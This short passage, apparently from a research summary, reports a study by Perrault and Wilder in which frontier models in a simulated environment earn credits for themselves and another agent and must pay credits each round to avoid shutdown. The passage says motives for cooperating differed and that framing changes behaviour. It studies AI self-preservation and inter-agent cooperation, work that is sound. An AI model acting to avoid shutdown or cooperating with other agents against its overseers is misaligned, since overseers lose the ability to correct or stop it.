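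Perrault and Wilder applied these methods to a set of current frontier models in a simulated environment. The models chose tasks that earned credits for themselves and for another agent, and every agent had to pay 10 credits a round to avoid being shut down. The researchers conclude that different models cooperated for substantively different reasons. They also warn that changing the framing or the model's suggested role can dramatically alter its behaviour, so a test that identifies a model's motive in one environment may not predict what it will do in another.
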